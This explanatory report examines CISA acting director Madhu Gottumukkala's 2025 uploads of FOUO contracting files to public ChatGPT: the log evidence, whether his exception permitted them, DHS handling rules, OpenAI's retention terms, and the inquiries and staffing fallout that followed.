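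The log entry behind each warning would be the most useful record, because security systems commonly store the time of an event separately from the time of its alert. If the uploads are dated July and the alerts August, the warnings were late. If both are dated August and the transfers succeeded, CISA's date is wrong. If the August entries are for blocked transfers, they would point to failed attempts. If the alerts are dated only in July, the officials had the wrong month.

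CISA's web traffic log would be a good check because it should show when Gottumukkala's government account last connected to ChatGPT. His ChatGPT account history could also show use from a device outside the agency's network. The written exception, if there is one, would show whether he still had permission in August, but not whether he used ChatGPT then.

Grassley asked for much of this in a letter dated February 5, 2026. He requested a list and copy of every document Gottumukkala had uploaded, all records of the actual scope of his use, and an unredacted copy of the internal review. He did not name security logs, but he defined "records" to include electronically stored information, which would cover them. He also asked whether Gottumukkala had continued to use public ChatGPT for official business, and a truthful answer would directly test the date McCarthy gave.

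The logs may not be kept permanently. When Gottumukkala was using ChatGPT, a rule required federal agencies to keep logs for 30 months, 12 in active storage and 18 in cheaper "cold" storage, according to *From M-21-31 to M-26-14* by Elastic, which sells software for searching logs. Under that rule, CISA would have had to keep its logs from July and August 2025 until early 2028.

In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a new rule that shortened the minimum time agencies must keep logs. According to Elastic, logs must now be searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year. That year ended in July or August 2026 for logs from Gottumukkala's last weeks on ChatGPT, so the rule no longer requires CISA to keep the logs that could settle the dates. CISA may have had other reasons to keep them, including the internal review, Grassley's request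 and general rules on federal records, and there is no evidence that it has deleted anything.

OMB's new rule, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), is also relevant to the idea of late warnings. It requires agencies to keep logs both to flag unusual activity in real time and to investigate a known or suspected compromise afterward. An August warning could have come from either kind of work, but the rule is too recent to show how CISA's sensors operated in 2025.

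### The claim that he uploaded "at least four" documents

One later account gives both the dates and the number of documents, but it is not a reliable source for either. On September 10, 2026, Freestone (2026) wrote in the TechRepublic article *CISA’s ChatGPT Incident Exposes a Bigger AI Governance Problem* that Gottumukkala had reportedly uploaded at least four sensitive documents between mid-July and early August 2025. The article links to Grassley's letter for this claim.

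The letter contains neither the number nor those dates. Grassley only quoted Politico's phrase "last summer" for when the uploads happened. He asked for a list of all the documents, which suggests that he did not know how many there were.

The number appeared before Freestone's article. On January 29, 2026, two days after Politico's report, Pandagle wrote that an internal audit had flagged "at least four" contracting documents, but did not identify the audit or say who had described it. Pandagle also mentioned the four officials who spoke anonymously, so a writer may have mistaken the number of officials for the number of documents, though this is only a guess. The figure could also be correct and come from someone with knowledge of the case.

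The dates seem to combine the two competing accounts. CISA says Gottumukkala stopped using ChatGPT in mid-July, and the officials say the warnings came in early August. Freestone made these dates the beginning and end of a single period of uploading, which would mean the uploads began at about the time McCarthy says all use had ended. Neither side is known to have described such a period. Until CISA or DHS releases a list of the files, the number of documents is unknown, and we can safely say only that the uploads took place in the summer of 2025.

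## Did the permission cover the documents that were uploaded?

The permission probably didn't cover the uploaded documents, as far as anyone outside the government can tell. CISA has said that it let Gottumukkala use public ChatGPT, but nobody has produced a permission to put FOUO documents into it, and the department's rules on such documents suggest that he didn't have one. He needed both permissions, because unblocking a website only lets an employee open it, and separate rules govern whether a particular file may leave the government.

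DHS had kept the two apart before: under the withdrawn 2023 policy, staff with approval to use ChatGPT could still enter only public information.

### What he reportedly uploaded

The files were CISA contracting documents, and none were classified, according to officials whose account TechRepublic summarized. TechRepublic's summary describes all of them as marked FOUO, while the Daily Caller News Foundation's describes only some that way. No outlet has given the files' titles or described their contents. Contracting documents can cover anything from office furniture to the software that protects a federal network, so the subject alone gives little idea of how sensitive these files were.

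Some later accounts made the files sound more secret than the officials had. The headline of Rude Vulture's *Acting Head of U.S. Cybersecurity Uploaded Confidential Files on Public ChatGPT* calls them confidential, although the article explains that they were not classified. The headline writer probably meant the word in its everyday sense. In the US government, however, Confidential is the lowest of three classification levels, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees how agencies protect sensitive information. FOUO is not one of the three levels. Officials use Confidential for information whose release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret where the damage would be serious, and Top Secret where it would be exceptionally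 grave.

The FOUO marking is also poor evidence of how much harm a leak would do. DHS's *Safeguarding Sensitive But Unclassified (For Official Use Only) Information* (2004), the directive that set the department's rules for FOUO material, let any employee or contractor apply the marking to information in eleven broad categories, from security plans for computer systems to anything "that could be sold for profit". Supervisors could also apply it to other information from their own offices. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2005) complained to the secretary of homeland security that the directive put "a cloak of secrecy over the entire agency". Staff must therefore follow the handling rules for a contract file marked FOUO, but its contents may be mundane.

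### Who may receive FOUO information

DHS issued the directive in May 2004 as number 11042 and revised it in January 2005 as 11042.1. The revision ended a requirement that employees sign nondisclosure agreements, according to OMB Watch's *DHS Cancels Nondisclosure Agreements for Unclassified Information* (2005). DHS's *Management Directive 11042.1 Safeguarding Sensitive But Unclassified (For Official Use Only) Information* (2015) still listed the revised directive, with the same stated purpose as the original. The details below come from the 2004 edition, and the revision may have changed some of them.

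A person could receive FOUO information only with a "need-to-know", which DHS defined as needing the information to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized government function. The recipient did not need a security clearance. The document's holder decided whether someone had a need-to-know, and was supposed to ask a supervisor or the document's originator when in doubt. According to the Homeland Security Digital Library's *Restricted Collection Rules of Use / Help Using CUI or FOUO Documents*, contractors and consultants could also qualify where official business required it. But a public ChatGPT account does not make OpenAI a contractor to CISA.

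The directive barred staff from passing FOUO information to unauthorized people "orally, visually, or electronically". It defined access as the "ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of information". By that definition, OpenAI had access to Gottumukkala's files as soon as the uploads finished, even if none of its employees opened them.

The directive is much older than ChatGPT, so the best guide is how it treated the technology of its day.

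| Channel | 2004 rule for FOUO information |
|---|---|
| US mail | Allowed in a sealed, opaque envelope |
| Fax | Allowed on an ordinary machine, though DHS encouraged secure ones |
| Regular email | Allowed if encryption or a secure system was impractical or unavailable |
| Personal email account | Not allowed, because of "inherent vulnerabilities" |
| DHS intranet | Allowed if everyone with access to the site had a need to know |
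| Public website | Not allowed |

Uploading a document to ChatGPT is similar to sending it to a personal email account, where a private company also keeps it on terms that the government did not negotiate. Someone defending the uploads could instead compare them to regular email. DHS accepted that an unencrypted message might pass through privately owned equipment when there was no practical alternative, so contact with a company's servers was not always a violation. But an email company carries the message to someone who is supposed to have a need to know, whereas a ChatGPT user gives the document to OpenAI itself, whose software processes it, answers questions about it and stores it.

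The directive also required computer systems that stored FOUO information to have formal security approval under federal and DHS standards. Public ChatGPT is not known to have had this approval in the summer of 2025, and OpenAI's later FedRAMP authorization covered other products.

A document stayed FOUO until its originator, or a manager responsible for the originator or the information, decided otherwise. As acting director, Gottumukkala was arguably such a manager for CISA's contracting files, so unlike an ordinary employee, he could have decided that a particular file no longer needed protection. Nobody has reported that he did. He later met CISA's chief information officer and chief counsel to discuss the proper handling of FOUO material, according to TechRepublic, which suggests that his colleagues still considered the files FOUO. The directive also made the head of each component responsible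 for ensuring that staff followed the handling rules, so that duty fell to him at CISA.

### What must follow an exposure

An employee who learned of a loss, an unauthorized disclosure or a suspected compromise had to report it to the originator and the local security official by the next working day. Incidents involving a DHS computer system also had to be reported to the component's computer security response center. Managers had to be told without delay if the exposure could lead to physical harm or compromise an operation.

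Under the 2004 directive, if the originator asked for an inquiry, a security official would look into the incident's cause and effect and whether discipline was appropriate. TechRepublic described the department's current policy in nearly the same terms, with penalties ranging from retraining or a formal warning to the loss of a security clearance. This suggests that this part of the directive, or something copied from it, was still in force when Gottumukkala uploaded the files. Because suspicion alone was enough to require a report, the department's internal review does not prove that he broke a rule.

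### Had DHS replaced the FOUO rules by 2025?

The government has been trying for years to replace FOUO and dozens of similar markings with a single system for controlled unclassified information (CUI). DHS had told ISOO that its CUI policy was complete by the end of September 2024, so the old directive may no longer have governed the files.

Old markings can remain on documents after an agency adopts a CUI policy. At the Defense Department, the FOUO marking became invalid when the new policy took effect, but staff did not have to re-mark older documents that stayed under the department's control, according to DoD guidance. Each FOUO document needs checking before it counts as CUI, since some FOUO information does not qualify. At DHS, the Coast Guard still used the term FOUO in its June 2025 notice about chatbots. Gottumukkala's files may have been older documents that still had the marking,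 or CISA may have kept using it on new ones.

If the files did qualify as CUI, he probably had less freedom to share them, because the CUI rules are federal regulations, which a department cannot waive as easily as its own directive. ISOO (2026) applied those regulations to AI in a notice on March 30. It prohibited agency staff from entering CUI into AI systems that do not meet the standards for protecting it and are connected to the internet or to infrastructure outside the agency's control. The notice came more than seven months after the reported uploads, but ISOO based the prohibition on regulations that already existed, so it is hard to argue that public ChatGPT was an acceptable place for CUI in 2025.

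### Did a new limit replace the 2023 one?

When Antoine McCord withdrew the 2023 guidance, he also ended its limit to public information. That could have mattered a great deal to employees with an exception, because no published rule specified what they could enter instead.

CISA may have repeated the old limit in the exception, set a different one, or said nothing about data. Because several employees had the exception, the agency may well have written standard terms for it. The written guidance that Grassley requested could show whether the exception covered the uploaded documents.

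If the permission did not specify which documents Gottumukkala could upload, the FOUO rules would still have limited what he could share. Those rules applied to every way of sharing a document and did not depend on the chatbot policy, so they stayed in force after that policy was withdrawn. An exception to one rule also normally leaves the others in place. The department's 2011 waiver procedure worked that way, so a request to unblock ChatGPT would not have covered the FOUO rules unless it named them too.

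CISA's technology office may also have lacked the authority to permit sharing FOUO documents. The 2004 directive put each component's security officer in charge of protecting FOUO information, under policies from the department's Office of Security. The technology office could reasonably decide whether someone could reach a website from the network, but it would have needed the security officer's agreement, or some authority that nobody has described, to relax the rules on the documents themselves.

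### Three descriptions of the permission

Marci McCarthy's statement for CISA was the narrowest because she said only that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT. That permission would cover the uploaded documents only if the "DHS controls" in her email to Hansen included a rule allowing FOUO material, and she did not mention one.

The best argument for a broader reading is that CISA said he used ChatGPT for work, and much of an agency head's work involves documents that are not public. The staff who approved his request could have foreseen that he would want help with such documents, and they may have accepted it. But permission to use ChatGPT for work did not have to cover every kind of work, as the 2023 policy had shown.

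The unnamed official who said that Gottumukkala "abused" his access did not identify a limit he had broken, at least in the remarks that reporters quoted. The exception may have had a written restriction on data that he ignored, or it may have had none and the official was thinking of the ordinary FOUO rules. The accusation fits those rules well, but it comes from one anonymous person.

*CISA Leadership's ChatGPT Security Lapse Demands Public Hearing*, a press release from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, went much further than CISA by saying that Gottumukkala "was authorized to upload" FOUO contracting materials after receiving special permission to use ChatGPT. Public Citizen gave no source for the claim that the uploads were authorized, and seems to have assumed that permission to use the tool included permission to share the files. In the same release, its technology advocate,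 J.B. Branch, called the episode "a fireable offense", which would be a strange way to describe an authorized upload. The claim of authorization is probably careless drafting, and is not good evidence that CISA approved the uploads.

McCarthy's claim about access has the best support, since nobody disputes it. The claim that Gottumukkala exceeded the permission is plausible but unproven without the permission's terms. No public evidence supports the claim that anyone authorized him to upload FOUO documents.

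### What OpenAI could do with the files

Once OpenAI had the files, its own terms governed what it could do with them. OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* (2025), updated on June 27, gives a good idea of those terms. OpenAI published it for South Korea, but it includes disclosures for US states and describes the same consumer services. An earlier version would have applied to anything Gottumukkala uploaded in May or most of June.

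Under the policy, OpenAI collected users' prompts and uploaded files, and the date and time of each request. It could share personal data with companies that provided services such as hosting and safety monitoring, and with government authorities when the law required it. It could also train its models on what people entered, unless they opted out. The policy did not cover content that OpenAI handled for business customers, who had separate agreements. OpenAI warned users to "take special care in deciding what information you provide".

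Nobody has said whether Gottumukkala had opted out of training. CISA could have required it as one of its controls. Opting out would have been a useful precaution, but it would not have stopped the transfer, because OpenAI has to receive a file before ChatGPT can answer questions about it.

If he had left training on, OpenAI would have tried to remove his identity from his conversations before training a model on them. In a leaflet from that August, OpenAI (2025) said it separated conversations from users' accounts and filtered out identifying information. It had also built a tool to mask personal details in training data. These steps protect people's privacy, but they would do less to protect a contracting document, where the sensitive part might be a price or a description of a network.

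A file normally stayed in the user's account for as long as the chat it belonged to, according to an undated OpenAI help page. If the user deleted the chat, OpenAI removed it from its systems within 30 days, unless it had to keep it for legal or security reasons or had already separated it from the account. Files saved in ChatGPT's library now remain there after the chat is deleted, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

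### The court order to keep deleted chats

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI could not follow its normal deletion schedule. The New York Times and other news organizations were suing it for copyright infringement and wanted to know whether deleted conversations contained evidence for their case. On May 13 a federal magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, as Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. Gottumukkala was due to start at CISA three days later.

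The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT but not to Enterprise or Edu, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26 under an agreement described in MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). The order was therefore in force throughout the period when Gottumukkala could have uploaded the documents, whether he stopped in mid-July or in August.

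So even if he deleted his chats promptly, OpenAI probably kept a copy. It is less certain that it kept the attached files. Willison and MLex described the order as mainly covering ChatGPT's output, whereas OpenAI said more broadly that it had to retain consumer "content". But if Gottumukkala asked for a summary of a contract, the answer could contain the sensitive parts even if OpenAI didn't keep the original file.

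The order also restricted who could see the preserved data. OpenAI said it stored the data separately, that only a small legal and security team could open it, and that it could be used only to meet legal obligations. On October 22, 2025, OpenAI said it was still holding some user data from April to September under those restrictions. Grassley later asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents. A request in the summer of 2025 could have removed them from Gottumukkala's account, but OpenAI might have had to keep a copy for the lawsuit.

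### Could the documents appear in someone else's answers?

Text from the files could have reached another ChatGPT user through the model only if Gottumukkala had left training on and OpenAI had chosen his conversations for training. The sensitive passages would also have had to get through the filtering, and the model would have had to learn them well enough to repeat them. Another user would then have had to enter a prompt that drew them out, despite the further training that OpenAI uses to discourage models from repeating their training data.

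No one has reported ChatGPT repeating text from the CISA documents to another user. That is only modest reassurance, because a stranger who received a line from a contract file would have no reason to recognize it. But even without such a leak, Gottumukkala's upload was an unauthorized disclosure under the FOUO rules if OpenAI had no need to know what was in the files.

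## Who looked into the exception, and what followed?

There have been two known inquiries into Gottumukkala's use of ChatGPT. DHS assessed in 2025 whether his uploads had done any harm, and in February 2026 Senator Charles Grassley asked CISA for the records behind the exception. Neither inquiry has led to a public finding, and only Grassley is known to have asked how Gottumukkala got the exception.

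### The internal review

Senior DHS officials began their review after security sensors flagged the uploads. They wanted to know whether the disclosures had compromised government security, according to Public TV (2026), an Indian outlet that ran a news agency's summary of the Politico report. Gottumukkala reviewed the uploads with senior DHS officials. Joseph Mazzara, then the department's acting general counsel, helped assess the risk, as did Antoine McCord, the DHS chief information officer who had ordered the restriction on ChatGPT in May. In August, Gottumukkala also discussed the incident with CISA's chief information officer, Robert Costello, and its chief counsel, Spencer Fisher.

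All of this comes from unnamed officials. All four of Politico's sources described the August meetings at CISA, but only two described the DHS review. One official mentioned Mazzara, and a different official mentioned McCord. The official who mentioned Mazzara also accused Gottumukkala of abusing his access, though inventing a lawyer's involvement would have no obvious benefit.

The officials described a review only of harm, not of the exception itself. DHS could assess harm by finding out what the files contained and who could have seen them, without asking who had approved the access or whether that person had the authority to do so. No outlet has reported that anyone at DHS asked either of those questions about the approval in 2025.

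McCord oversaw the department's technology, so he was well placed to judge the harm. But he may have approved the exception himself or left such decisions to CISA, so he would have been a poor judge of it. Costello had a similar problem because his office had received the request.

Public TV reported that the outcome of the review was unclear. Gottumukkala kept running CISA for about six months after the August meetings, so any penalty did not include removal from the post at the time. He could have received a warning or retraining that was not made public, or DHS could have decided that no action was necessary.

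The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes security guidance, later claimed that nobody acted on the alerts. This contradicts the officials' account that the warnings led to meetings at CISA within the month and a review by senior DHS officials. The claim would be more defensible if the group meant that nobody acted quickly enough to prevent repeat uploads, but it is unclear whether any occurred after the first warning. The group may also have mistaken the lack of a reported outcome for a lack of response.

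### Grassley's eight questions

Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on February 5, 2026, nine days after Politico's report. Grassley gave him until February 19 to answer eight questions, which in shortened form were:

1. Is each allegation in the Politico report accurate?
2. Why did you seek and obtain permission to use public ChatGPT, and what records show the basis for the approval?
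3. What was the "short-term and limited" scope of your use, and what was the actual scope?
4. Did anyone give you guidance about that scope?
5. Which documents did you upload? (He wanted a list and copies.)
6. What did the internal review find? (He wanted an unredacted copy.)
7. Has anyone tried to contact OpenAI about removing the documents, and if not, why not?
8. Have you continued to use public ChatGPT for official business, and do you plan to?

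Even a plain yes or no to the first question would be news, because McCarthy's statement for CISA had not addressed the FOUO documents.

Grassley did not ask directly who approved the exception, when it began and ended, or what the "DHS controls" were. CISA would probably reveal some of this if it handed over the approval records and any written guidance. He also did not ask about the other employees who had exceptions, so CISA could answer all eight questions in full without mentioning them.

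Grassley addressed the letter to Gottumukkala, whose conduct was in question. Gottumukkala could explain better than anyone why he wanted ChatGPT, but as acting director he would also have had a say in which records CISA released. The letter was a request, not a subpoena, and Grassley did not mention any consequence for missing the deadline.

### Has CISA answered?

No reply to Grassley's letter is public. Gottumukkala appeared before House appropriators on February 11, six days after the letter, at a hearing about a possible lapse in DHS funding. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA’s acting chief says 70 staff were reassigned to other DHS offices* (2026) listed the ChatGPT uploads among the controversies around him but reported no testimony about them. Politico had not yet published the story when he appeared at his previous hearing, on January 21.

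In January, Gottumukkala was asked about orders moving CISA employees to other parts of DHS, and he answered that those happened "not in my time". He revised this in February, saying that about 70 employees had received such orders over the past year. The orders have nothing to do with ChatGPT, but the change in his answer is a good reason for Grassley to want documents as well as Gottumukkala's own account.

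On June 11, Grassley (2026) wrote to CISA again about a different exposure. Reporters had found that a contractor's employee kept passwords and cloud keys for CISA systems in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Some of the keys reportedly still worked 48 hours after the repository went offline. His questions included which CISA policies governed contractors' use of public versions of cloud platforms. He mentioned his February letter about ChatGPT but did not say whether anyone had answered it.

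That omission is weaker evidence than it may seem. In the same passage, Grassley mentioned letters he had sent in April 2024 about the security of critical infrastructure, and he also didn't say whether those had been answered. CISA (2024) had replied on behalf of DHS that June. But his office published that reply, so it might well have published one about ChatGPT too if CISA had sent it.

CISA could also have replied without providing the records, as it did in an earlier case involving a cyberattack on the agency. In a follow-up letter in March 2025, Grassley complained that CISA's former director had described notices and a risk assessment in a response to him, but that the agency had failed to provide the documents. CISA has most likely not answered him about ChatGPT, although it may have replied privately or in part.

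### Thompson and Public Citizen

Representative Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, responded to the ChatGPT story in a statement quoted by Hansen. He said of Gottumukkala, "At best, he's in over his head, if not unfit to lead." He also accused Noem and her circle of wrecking the department's credibility.

Thompson was already a critic of Gottumukkala and had questioned him about staffing, Costello and a failed polygraph test at a hearing a week earlier. His statement is therefore better evidence of how congressional Democrats saw Gottumukkala than of anything new about the exception.

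Public Citizen wanted senators to hold a public hearing immediately, but there is no sign that the Senate held one. Branch, who thought Gottumukkala should lose his job, compared the uploads to a mistake "you might expect from an intern on their first day". Branch also blamed "procurement and governance failures, not just individual judgment". If CISA gave its acting director access to a blocked tool without telling him what he could put into it, firing him would not fix that failure for the next person given an exception.

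### The first attempt to move Costello

Gottumukkala's dispute with Costello became public before the ChatGPT story did. On Thursday, January 15, 2026, Costello learned of his "management-directed reassignment", which gave him about a week to accept a job elsewhere in DHS or resign. Three unnamed officials said that Gottumukkala had directly approved the order, according to TechRepublic's *Acting CISA Director Pushed to Remove Agency CIO* (2026). Other political appointees, including CISA cybersecurity division head Nick Andersen, had received no warning and objected sharply. DHS headquarters stopped the transfer before the end of Friday.

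McCarthy said that DHS headquarters made senior personnel decisions, and that they were "not made in a vacuum, independently by one individual, or on a whim". Gottumukkala said much the same at the January 21 hearing. MeriTalk reported that he neither confirmed nor denied that he had tried to oust Costello.

Nextgov/FCW confirmed the cancelled transfer with people familiar with it, according to Government Executive's *Democrats press CISA’s acting chief over major staffing cuts* (2026). This is good evidence that the order existed, but it does not show who wanted it. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House committee, told reporters he did not know whose decision it was, but added that "it was stopped, which is probably a good thing", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Lawmakers probe CISA leader over staffing decisions* (2026).

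The officials' version is somewhat more convincing. It would be odd for headquarters to decide carefully to move Costello, then give up the idea a day later because appointees complained. Such a quick reversal makes more sense if Gottumukkala had pushed the order through with little consultation. But someone at headquarters may also have supported him and then been overruled.

Two of the officials attributed the dispute to Costello's frequent pushback on policy matters, and two cited disagreements over contracts. Costello had a part in the ChatGPT request and the August meetings, and the policy matters could have included ChatGPT, but none of the officials is reported to have said that they did.

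### The second order, and Gottumukkala's removal

On Thursday, February 26, news broke that Costello had received transfer orders again. The motives for the orders were "not clear", and he had several offers for his next job, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA CIO expected to leave agency after receiving transfer orders* (2026). One offer was reportedly at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, another part of DHS.

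Late the same day, DHS removed Gottumukkala from CISA and made him director of strategic implementation at DHS headquarters. Andersen, who had objected to Costello's first transfer, became acting director.

Cybersecurity Dive wrote that Gottumukkala "finally succeeded" in removing Costello hours before losing his own post. He may have, but headquarters had blocked the move in January and must at least have tolerated it in February. Headquarters may also have wanted to change CISA's leadership more broadly. According to Axios, Politico reported that Kevin Diana, the agency's acting head of human resources, had also recently been reassigned. The published evidence does not show whether Gottumukkala persuaded headquarters to remove Costello or headquarters moved both him and Costello for its own reasons.

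Later articles did not clear this up. CyberScoop's *CISA CIO Robert Costello exits agency* referred to "conflicting accounts" of whether Gottumukkala had tried to force Costello out. In its article on the departure, MeriTalk wrote that Gottumukkala had sought to suspend Costello and the officials who administered Gottumukkala's polygraph test. That seems to combine two disputes, because the other accounts describe Costello's case as a transfer and treat the suspensions over the polygraph separately.

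Costello announced on Tuesday, March 3, that he was leaving CISA that week and leaving government after 23 years, 18 of them at DHS. In the parts of his LinkedIn post that the outlets quoted, he thanked his team and did not mention Gottumukkala. Andersen praised his "commitment, integrity, and impact".

### Why did DHS move Gottumukkala?

A senior DHS official, speaking anonymously, told Axios that the move was part of Noem's "broader efforts to stop waste, fraud and abuse". The official said Gottumukkala had done "a remarkable job in a thankless task" and credited him with "wrangling contracts to save American taxpayer dollars". The official did not mention ChatGPT in the remarks that news outlets quoted.

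Politico's sources said Noem moved Gottumukkala to avoid the political fallout of firing him after widespread complaints that he was unsuited to the job, according to a summary in Raw Story's *Noem refused to fire 'asleep at the wheel' ally* (2026). India West, which also summarized Politico, wrote that he had angered career staff and Trump appointees by abruptly cancelling a $30 million contract for identifying vulnerable government devices. DHS, however, praised his handling of contracts. The files he put into ChatGPT were also contracting documents, but nobody has linked them to the cancelled contract.

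Thompson welcomed the change. He said he had made his concerns about Gottumukkala clear "time and again" and looked forward to working with Andersen.

No source shows that the ChatGPT exception caused either man's departure. News reports listed the uploads as one of several controversies, alongside the polygraph and the attempt to remove Costello. Senior DHS officials had known about the uploads since the previous summer and had left Gottumukkala in charge, so the uploads alone were evidently not enough to make the department replace him. The January publicity may have added to the pressure, since he lost the post a month later, but by then he was facing several other complaints.

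### Later inquiries

Neither the DHS inspector general nor any congressional committee appears to have published a finding about the exception or the uploads.

On March 13, 2026, Representative James Walkinshaw and four other House Democrats asked the inspectors general of DHS and the intelligence community to look into how officials had handled Gottumukkala's failed polygraph tests and the staff who arranged them. This was the closest thing to a formal request for an outside investigation of the exception. They did not mention ChatGPT in their letter (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), so investigators acting on it would have no particular reason to examine the exception.

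DHS dropped its investigation of those staff members later that month and cleared them, two officials said in Nextgov/FCW's *DHS drops investigation into former acting CISA chief’s failed polygraph exam* (2026). Noem had also left by then, and the Senate had confirmed Markwayne Mullin, an Oklahoma Republican, as secretary of homeland security the week before.

In September, Freestone used the case to argue that approving an AI tool is different from controlling everything people do with it, but still could not report what the internal review had found. CISA still had an acting director that month, according to *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (Geller, 2026).

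Most of the people who could explain the exception no longer hold the posts they had in 2025. Gottumukkala has left CISA, Costello has left government, and Wilkinson reported in 2026 that McCord was leaving DHS. An investigator would now have to rely heavily on the approval records and written guidance that Grassley requested, if CISA created them and still has them.
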